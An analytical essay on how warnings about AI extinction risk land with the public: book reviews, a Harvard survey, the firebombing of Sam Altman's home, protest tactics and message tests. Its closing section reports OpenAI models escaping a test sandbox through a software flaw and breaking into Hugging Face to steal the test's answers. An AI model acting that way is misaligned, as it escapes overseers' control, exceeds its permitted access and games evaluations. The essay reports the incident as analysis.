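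### Reviewers, buyers and politicians

The title put off at least one reviewer, Williams (2026), who explains in *Book review* that he left his free copy unread because the title was so hyperbolic. He changed his mind after seeing the book mentioned repeatedly and hearing that people he respected thought it worth reading. A reader without such acquaintances might never have returned to it. Williams found the book's account of machine learning useful but its certainty frustrating, and he worried that it would polarise a debate already tilted to extremes.

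The reviewer for BJGP Life, a site for family doctors, nearly blushed when writing down the book's message because it seemed melodramatic, but called the case "grimly persuasive". In *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, Albergotti (2025) thought the outcome the book predicts was very unlikely, but credited the book with explaining that nobody fully understands the largest AI models. He also quoted Stephen Marche's review in The New York Times, which likened reading the book to listening to insufferable undergraduates on their first mushroom trip.

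Other critics attacked the argument or the writing, so a milder title would have answered few of their complaints. Reason called the claim extraordinary and the evidence a chain of thought experiments. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed the book as partly "third-rate sci-fi", though its reviewer found Yudkowsky harder to ignore than most doomsayers. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than its authors' earlier work but less coherent. Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read.

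Soares had anticipated part of this reaction. By courage he means stating the full danger, and he accepts that speakers who seem arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash. But a title that allows no exceptions makes courage hard to distinguish from arrogance or overconfidence. Williams objected to the confidence itself and to the authors' pride in avoiding words like "maybe".

Some people who share Yudkowsky and Soares's concern also disliked the book's title. *The title is reasonable*, written by someone slightly less confident than they are, responds to three complaints: that the title exaggerates, that its overconfidence will damage their credibility and that of their allies, and that the most extreme views will get the most attention. It answers the first by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares plainly believe the title, and the second by saying that they made no obvious error in reasoning.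 The second answer defends them against blame, but they could still lose credibility, because an audience can stop trusting people who reasoned carefully. The reply grants more to the third complaint and suggests that anyone who believes "everyone probably dies but it's hard to know" should argue for that publicly.

The title didn't prevent commercial success. The book reached The New York Times bestseller list dated 5 October 2025, and the publisher's description on Apple Books says The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the year's best books. The bestseller ranking partly reflects existing support, because in June Soares had asked readers who already cared about AI risk to order early so that the book would reach the list and attract national attention. It's therefore unclear from the ranking how many people bought the book because of its title. No poll appears to have isolated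 the book's effect on public opinion.

By June 2025 some members of Congress had praised the book in private, but none would endorse it publicly. Some on the American right did talk with Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares discussed the book with staff of The American Conservative, and Shapira's *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* links to "Can We Stop the AI Apocalypse?", an interview of Yudkowsky by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. The book also drew unwelcome attention when the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home referred to it.

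A year after the book was published, Congress reacted much more strongly to Jacob Coxon's warning and similar statements from his colleagues at Anthropic than it had to the book. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported a House Democrat's call to act urgently. Coxon's words were about as blunt as the book's title, which suggests that legislators responded more to who was speaking, or to what had happened in AI since the book came out, than to the wording. The book may have made some of them more receptive, but that is hard to establish. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already joined forces the week before on a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*.

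### The Harvard survey

The best numbers on how an audience responds to the book's argument come from surveys at the talk Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI trained on human writing will understand human values better. Questions from the audience took another 13 minutes. Of about 180 people present, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 answered one afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the two surveys for 89 people.

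The first question asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". People chose from seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as the midpoints, 50% and 70%. The average rose by only about 6 points. Because the median is reported as the midpoint of a range, it could rise 20 points if a few people near the middle crossed the 60% line.

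Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, a net gain of two people. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. People's average confidence in their estimates also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

The largest changes in estimated risk were among people who knew least about the subject:

| Familiarity before the talk | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Average change |
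|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before.

Among those with a little familiarity, nine people changed their answers and all nine moved up. If each had been equally likely to move up or down, all nine would have moved up one time in 512. The drop among experts comes from two people, and two random changes would both be downward one time in four, so it isn't evidence that experts found the argument weak. They may have heard it before. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had just learned a lot may have rated their earlier knowledge lower than they would have beforehand.

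Everyone surveyed had chosen to attend an evening event about the book. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed with the sentence about global priorities, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Some of the gap may reflect the passage of time. But because the audience was self-selected, its high estimates are useless as a guide to public opinion. People repelled by the title probably didn't attend. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If those who disliked the talk were more likely to skip the second, the matched answers exaggerate the talk's effect.

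The survey had no control group, which matters less here than it would for a month-long campaign, because little else could have changed people's minds within about an hour. But an hour of thinking about AI with a less alarmed speaker might also have raised some estimates, and anonymity only reduces the pressure to agree with Soares. Everybody heard the same talk, so the survey can't show whether bluntness helped. Testing that would require a second audience to hear the same argument under a cautious title.

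The 70% figure assumes that companies proceed unimpeded, so it is not the audience's overall forecast of doom. For example, someone who thinks the risk is 70% if governments leave the companies alone and 10% if they intervene, and who considers the two equally likely, has an overall estimate of 40%. Both surveys used the same wording, so it doesn't explain the rise, but it makes the comparison with the 5% median among AI researchers misleading, since their question had no such condition. The answers also don't measure agreement with the book's title, because the question included disempowerment and didn't assume that anyone would build a superintelligence.

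### Does a message about death make people stop listening?

Trippenbach and colleagues predict that most people will dismiss the title. They base this on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defensive. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death while others write about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. Researchers then compare, for instance, how harshly the two groups judge someone who criticises their country.

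A 2010 review by Burke, Martens and Faucher covered 277 such experiments and found a moderate average effect. Later replications have been less encouraging. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated a classic experiment in more than a dozen laboratories and couldn't reproduce the original result, even where the theory's proponents had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory disputed how the project selected and analysed its samples, but the basic effect is in doubt.

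Even a solid effect on people's preference for a patriotic essay would not show that they dismiss warnings. Psychologists who apply the theory to health hold that people who consciously think about death may deny that they are at risk or may resolve to protect themselves, for example by exercising more. The theory alone doesn't determine which response a book title will produce.

Two of Trippenbach and colleagues' own examples are evidence against a general aversion to messages about death. They found that news of suicides linked to chatbots aroused unusually strong public interest. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. They attribute its success to the public's familiarity with Hiroshima and the Second World War, which made the danger easy to imagine. This explanation doesn't depend on viewers avoiding thoughts of death,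 which a film about nuclear war constantly brings to mind.

It fits better with two other barriers they describe, people's difficulty grasping exponential growth and their tendency to engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Either barrier, or simple disbelief, could explain why extinction ranked last in their message test, even if no one was defending against the thought of death. The remedies differ, since a message that seems remote needs a concrete example, while one that frightens people into denial may need a milder tone.

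After an hour-long event about everyone dying, only six of the 89 people in the Harvard audience lowered their estimates. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that people who attend such events are unusually willing to think about mortality. No experiment appears to have tested the prediction on the title itself. A good test would randomly assign people to see either the real title or "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Loses Their Job". To isolate the effect of mentioning death, the researchers would also need to check that people found the two claims equally believable.

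### Crying wolf

The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has described a different worry, a crying-wolf problem for AI-safety advocates, in which people start to discount their predictions because companies keep releasing new systems and no disaster has followed.

The usual reply is that few prominent advocates have made a specific prediction that has since failed. The open letters of 2023 named no date for a catastrophe, and asking for regulation as a precaution isn't the same as predicting disaster without it. The book's prediction hasn't failed either, because it depends on someone building a superintelligence, and nobody has publicly shown one yet.

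Suppose one forecaster thinks a superintelligence built with today's methods would have a 95% chance of killing everyone, and another thinks 10%. If someone builds one and humanity survives, an observer should shift the odds between them by 18 to 1 in favour of the second forecaster, since survival had a 90% chance on one view and 5% on the other. A year in which nobody builds one shouldn't shift the odds at all. This protects the book's warning from being proved wrong before the disaster, but it also means the warning can't earn trust by being proved right beforehand. Albergotti noticed this problem when he complained that there was no way to disprove the book's thesis.

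The public may not remember exactly what a warning claimed. OpenAI delayed the full release of its early model GPT-2 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, and critics now cite the episode as though the company had predicted doom. People who see only the main title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book may make a similar mistake and take "it" to mean AI in general, which companies have already built without killing everyone. The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, makes clear that "it" means superhuman AI.

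A warning can also look false because it worked. Before 2000, programmers spent years fixing software that stored the year as two digits, and when little went wrong, many people concluded that the danger had been imaginary. If governments banned superintelligence and kept the ban in place, Yudkowsky and Soares might look wrong for the rest of their lives.

Some people who take the danger seriously therefore want advocates to stress their uncertainty, so they keep their credibility if AI progress slows. Others answer that hedged language rarely produces urgent action and mostly protects a speaker's standing with technical experts. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that the title might turn some people off, but that someone had to say what was happening and see how the world responded.

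Much of this disagreement depends on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Preserving credibility for the 2040s matters very little if superintelligence is a few years away and would probably kill everyone. But if it is decades away, advocates will need the public to listen many more times, and a warning that people remember as false could do lasting harm.

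## Protest, an attack on Sam Altman's home and the label "doomer"

A warning can also harm its cause if somebody treats it as a reason for violence. Opponents of the AI-safety movement say this happened in San Francisco in April 2026.

### The attack and the criminal case

At about 4 am on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff told investigators that he said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt in either incident. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at the headquarters, and authorities allege he was responsible for both, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with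 attempted murder* (2026).

Officials say he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document that threatened Altman and discussed "our impending extinction". He allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to lead by example. A Substack account in his name had posted about the risk of extinction and about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When reporters asked about the account in April, the FBI said it still had work to do on that material.

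State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, among other crimes, and he could face between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors charged him with damaging property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender blamed "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm" and said Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026).

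In June, Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the suspect's hotel to request a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. Rodríguez (2026), in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court*, reported that a court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. His lawyer wasn't seeking diversion at that point, but she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and no verdict appears to have been reported since.

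If the allegations are true, fear of extinction was part of his stated motive. Psychosis could still help explain why he turned to violence when other people with the same fear do not.

### Who got the blame

Two days after the attack, Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, 2026). "Doomer" is a usually mocking word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, though some people call themselves doomers. According to NonZero Newsletter, Krishnan also singled out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

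Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said that some of the conversation about AI was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas have consequences. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, reported that Lehane criticised two extremes, people who promise everyone a beachside life of painting in watercolours and doomers, who he said have a "very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said companies should explain better how AI will benefit people.

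Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, read Discord posts by the suspect and concluded that talk of AI existential risk had radicalised him over a long period. In Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, she argued that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence.

This is a claim about causes, so advocates can't refute it by condemning the attack. Fernandez conceded part of it in *Why I'm Teaching TikTokers About Existential Risk*, writing that the attacker seemed to hold ideas quite similar to those Fernandez wanted to spread. But a person can contribute to a crime without being at fault. If a journalist truthfully reports that a factory is poisoning a river, and a reader then attacks the manager, the report may have helped cause the attack, but few people would conclude that the journalist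 should have kept quiet. Forum posts also can't show what the suspect would have done if he had never heard of AI existential risk.

Blaming only the industry's critics is also inconsistent. In *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, Platformer notes that Altman himself once wrote of "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and asks why people who believe that should stay calm. Hours after the attack, Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

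Some of those assigning blame for the attack overstate the role of provocative style. Nothing in the published allegations suggests that jokes, memes or lurid titles were decisive, so a calmer version of the same warning might have affected the suspect in the same way. He could have read about extinction in the soberly worded statement that Altman signed in 2023.

People can also be hostile to AI without believing it will cause human extinction. A few days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 shots at the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers", but police had not announced a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton University group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases in one year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres.

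### How AI-safety groups responded

On the day of the attack, the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, a protest group that wants governments to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, had more to explain because the suspect had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier.

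PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) said the suspect had posted 34 messages, attended no events and held no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one that they found ambiguous. After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages as part of a routine ban, then stopped when the group realised that investigators might need them. Stop AI, a separate group, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him it would, and he stopped posting.

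PauseAI accused some commentators of using the attack to discredit peaceful advocacy. It argued that frightened people who have no organised movement to join may act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, similarly told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". This is plausible, but the case gives it little support. The suspect had found two groups that offered peaceful alternatives and, if the charges are true, turned to violence anyway. But people whom such groups talked out of violence would not appear in the news.

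Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it was wrong to blame the AI-safety community. But he said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so he wanted the community to work continually on preventing radicalisation.

### "Doomer" as a political label

Opponents were using the label before the attack. In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. Sacks's main evidence, as reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

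That comparison can't isolate the effect of donors' money, since the two countries differ in their media, politics and economies. Sacks also relied on Weiss-Blatt's estimate that donors had spent more than $1 billion, but her figure covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk, including technical research as well as publicity. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the dangers those donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor, replied that it supported nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also saw enormous potential benefits.

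The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump also call the AI-safety community "doomers" and accuse it of favouring regulation that would help Anthropic. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums.

Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, described reporting by Lorenz and Johnston that connected Build American AI, an affiliate of one such committee, to two accounts on X: "Doomers are dumb", which mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer", which appeared to belong to one of them. Two weeks before the attack on Altman's home, the "John Doomer" account replied to a warning about AI with a picture of an assault rifle and the phrase "we don't call 911". If the connection is real, people on the industry's side helped produce the violent rhetoric that others blamed on the movement.

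### Provocation, disruption and violence

Blaming "doomers" for the attack treats lawful provocation, disruptive protest and violence as one thing, though they differ legally and morally. Lawful provocation, such as a meme, a book title or a loud march, offends or alarms people. Disruptive protest, such as blocking a company's entrance, gets in people's way and often breaks the law, but isn't meant to injure anyone. Violence is conduct that injures people or is intended to.

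PauseAI accepts only lawful protest. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in May 2023, and it held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. In June 2025, its supporters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office over the company's safety commitments. At the time of the attack on Altman's home, Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, was preparing for a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

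Elmore told Goldman that Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning deliberate, nonviolent lawbreaking, and that she "kicked them out" over it. The two founded Stop AI in 2024 and joined protests against OpenAI, and the group blocked the company's entrance. In November 2025, the group made national news when a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The next month, Reichstadter went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

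Reichstadter also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. The same month, Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop releasing its most advanced models if its competitors did the same. A hunger strike is drastic, but it obstructs nobody and endangers only the striker. Later protests included "Stop the AI Race" in San Francisco in March 2026 and the July march that fellows from Plz Don't Kill Us attended.

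In one case, in November 2025, callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told staff to shelter in place. He had disappeared after allegedly assaulting a Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it had warned security teams at the major AI companies. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

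Kirchner's history is a better example of escalation for critics to cite than the attack on Altman's home, because he had been a committed activist rather than an occasional visitor to a forum. The groups also distinguished between tactics in his case. PauseAI expelled him for wanting to break the law, and Stop AI removed him and alerted his possible targets.

### What radical protest does to support

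One of Kat Woods's defenders credited the radical flank effect with helping groups more moderate than PETA. Radicals might make moderates look reasonable by comparison, but they might also make the whole movement look dangerous. Social scientists have found evidence of both benefit and harm, though they have not always measured support for the same thing.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The Activist's Dilemma*, ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. They randomly assigned people to learn about moderate protests or more extreme ones, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Extreme tactics reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five. People saw the extreme actions as immoral and identified less with the protesters, largely regardless of their earlier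 views on the issue.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. It reports two experiments with a total of 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of a second group that was radical for some of them. They supported the moderate group more when the second group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect.

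Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

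The British study had no control group, and a United Nations climate summit took place during the same period. People who followed the news closely might have learned more about Just Stop Oil and also warmed to environmental groups because of the summit. The two sets of randomised experiments rule out this kind of explanation, but their participants read short descriptions of protests instead of being delayed by them.

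All three findings can hold at once. Suppose 30 of 100 people support a radical group, 50 support a moderate one and 60 support the cause. After the radicals block a road, those numbers might be 20, 53 and 58. The radicals have lost support, as in the experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, and so has the cause. The moderates have gained support, as in the other two studies. A moderate group that looked only at its own support would call the blockade a success, but an advocate who needed a majority for a new law might not.

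### Can the public tell moderates from radicals?

As with PETA and the Humane Society, radical AI protests can help moderates only if people know of the moderates and see them as separate from the radicals. Simpson and colleagues ensured this by describing both groups to their participants. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning in Britain for about fifty years, whereas PauseAI and Stop AI are new, have similar names and share some of their history. Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who studies anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that it is easy to conflate groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology.

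Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a disruptive protest raises support for PauseAI by 3 points among people who can tell the group from Stop AI and lowers support by 6 points among people who can't. PauseAI gains support overall only if more than two-thirds of the public can tell the two groups apart. If 40% can, its support falls by 2.4 points.

The word "doomer" makes it harder to distinguish moderates from radicals, because it covers a cautious academic, a meme account and a man accused of attempted murder. People who see doomers as one group have no moderates to contrast with the radicals, and are more likely to judge everyone by association. Elmore expects this to change as the public learns more about AI and finds it harder "to paint [all of us] with one brush". That may happen, but in the week of the attack she landed in Washington to promote a peaceful demonstration and had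 to answer questions about a firebombing instead.

The experiments also offer little support for using blunt messages to make other advocates look moderate. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics produced the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares make a radical demand, a worldwide ban on superintelligence, but pursue it by lawful means. The results give no particular reason to expect their book title to make a warning about a 10% risk sound mild, though it might. Woods's memes are neither a radical demand nor a radical tactic.

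The attack on Altman's home, by an individual, is even further from what the researchers studied. No group in the movement claimed responsibility, and no moderate could offer to negotiate on the attacker's behalf. Even if an attempted killing made peaceful groups more popular, that would not justify it.

### No poll on the attack or the label

No poll appears to have measured whether the attack changed how worried people are about AI, whether people approve or disapprove of the protests or hunger strikes, or whether the word "doomer" makes people dismiss a warning.

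The figures that circulated at the time don't resolve these questions. Angelo cited an NBC News poll in which 26% of American voters viewed AI positively and 46% negatively, but the poll covered AI in general. Stanford University published its annual AI Index three days after the attack, too soon for the report to capture any effect.

Angelo also quoted Instagram and TikTok comments that cheered the attack, and took them as a sign of widespread fear. But the comments can't show how common such approval was, and some commenters may have disliked Altman or the industry rather than feared extinction. Well-funded political committees presumably use the label "doomer" because they think it works, but that isn't evidence that it lowers anyone's concern.

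## Extinction, jobs or children: tests that compare messages

People who think the public will dismiss talk of extinction often recommend messages about lost jobs or harm to children instead. Since late 2025, several groups have compared such messages. Messages about extinction did badly in two of these tests and better in a third, which gave people a real incident to think about.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

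Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025, asking them to pick the most and the least compelling of four messages at a time.

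The simplest way to score this method, known as MaxDiff, is to count how often people picked a message as the most compelling, subtract how often they picked it as the least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. Suppose ten people see the same four messages:

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
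| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The scores add up to zero because every answer contains one "most" and one "least". Some messages must therefore score below zero, even if all of them are good.

A message's score also depends on the other messages in the test. Suppose we replace the jobs message with one about AI making parking apps confusing, and all ten people pick the new message as the least compelling. Of the five who had picked jobs as the most compelling, three now pick children, one picks weapons and one picks extinction. Extinction's score rises from −0.4 to +0.2, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

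In the real test, messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk ranked last. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance differences in who answered the survey probably don't explain large gaps between themes.

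A bigger weakness is that each theme had only three messages. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme's average. The other two averaged zero, meaning people picked them as most and least compelling about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, since jobs and children beat the other themes however the messages were framed. But the therapist message suggests that wording can also matter a lot. Within the two winning themes, messages that stated a risk did better than appeals to consensus or emotional stories.

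### What last place means

Because the scores are relative, finishing last of six doesn't show that the extinction messages backfired. They could have made people more worried than before, even if people preferred the other messages. The test also didn't measure whether people believed the messages or trusted the speaker.

The top-ranked message, about jobs, also has limits. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

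The paper's abstract states that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Fourth is still a poor result, but the difference matters to people who make memes and TikToks for young adults.

The messages were also similar in length, which probably put the extinction message at a disadvantage. Few people can work out from one sentence why a computer program would kill them, whereas losing a job needs no explanation. The result is therefore a better guide to slogans and short advertisements than to a half-hour video.

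### Worried about AI, but more worried about other things

Trippenbach and his co-author Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues came from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously and write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. But they want campaigns to begin with harms that people already recognise, then push for safeguards such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risks.

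The message test supports the strategy they favour, so it would be useful for someone with a different strategy to repeat it. They acknowledge that the strategy could fail if politicians respond with only a small measure, such as age limits for chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues also draw on a survey the foundation ran in June 2025 in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, with about 2,000 people in each country. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were concerned about its effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. The team infers that advocates can make AI a higher priority by linking it to problems that already rank highly.

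Voters also worry about extinction more than they prioritize it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% listed AI among their top two issues.

Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from public indifference. He started ControlAI's campaign to brief politicians directly about extinction, and he argues that most people and policymakers have never heard of the risk. He thinks other AI policy groups act as if the main obstacle were persuading people, which makes them worry too much about seeming respectable. If he is right, extinction messages score badly because the risk is unfamiliar, and advocates should talk about it more.

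### A British trial with environmental harms

A later trial gave people more time with each subject. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder who is new to AI safety, reports that the Social Change Lab randomised 3,467 British adults in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act on different AI harms after they had read about them. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

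Extinction therefore came last in a second country, with a different method and more than a sentence of explanation, so its low ranking is harder to blame on MaxDiff or a few badly written messages. The result also weakens the argument that people only need to hear about the risk, although reading about it once in a survey is limited exposure.

The six themes in the American test didn't include the environment, which may be part of why jobs came first there. A score of 14 on the index doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and a theme that scores exactly 100 has probably set the top of the scale.

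Over a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. A signature is better evidence of action than a stated intention, but the figure covers all participants, so it can't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often than those who read about data centres.

The essay finds the same pattern outside the survey. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes much less effort than travelling to a march. The more useful difference is that the town's residents had a specific project to stop and a realistic chance of stopping it, while a voter who becomes frightened of superintelligence has no equivalent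 local decision to influence.

### Conservatives and liberals with dials

In a dial test, people listen to a script and continuously adjust a dial or slider to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of dial-test focus groups, held on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August. The firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

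The script was meant to build support for regulating AI. To gain credibility, it began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children before introducing catastrophic risks. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the OpenAI models that escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect," as people who had taken catastrophic risk as speculation in the first script now had a real example of something like it.

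The executives' warning may have failed with conservatives more because of who gave it than because it was about extinction. Some people dislike the messenger too much to consider the warning. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* quotes a 75-year-old Democrat who thought Musk's intelligence was "outweighed by his avarice and hubris". Listeners also have an obvious reason to doubt the sincerity of an executive who warns about a product while selling it, whereas the Hugging Face story doesn't depend on an executive's word.

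Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, because users didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The replacement claim, that AI is dehumanising, did better. Engagious also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The second script could have worked better because of any of these changes, or because the later groups happened to contain more receptive people.

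Focus groups also can't show what share of the public a script would persuade. If a script persuaded 20 of 40 participants, the true share could easily be anywhere from 35% to 65%, even if the researchers had drawn all 40 at random from the whole country. In practice, people who agree to attend a focus group are unusual, and they hear each other's opinions, so one confident speaker can sway several answers. These groups also left out people who are neither conservative nor liberal. Engagious published no scores, so the size of its "sizable" effect is unknown. Focus groups are good at revealing objections that a script's writers hadn't thought of, as these did with the line about AI making people dumber.

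*The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) used dials to test five policy messages in a December 2025 survey of 2,911 British adults. The best messages named someone responsible, a tangible consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages that named nobody and offered no plan did well while people were listening but "collapsed on reflection". Horror at the Hugging Face story could fade in the same way.

In the first round of the focus groups, participants also supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government safety testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch off AI systems in a crisis. An advocate who wants only these measures may never need to mention extinction, but one who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence probably does, because lost jobs alone don't justify a ban.

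### What the break-in proves

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had been taking a hacking test with some of their usual safeguards deliberately switched off. They got out through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on this narrow goal.

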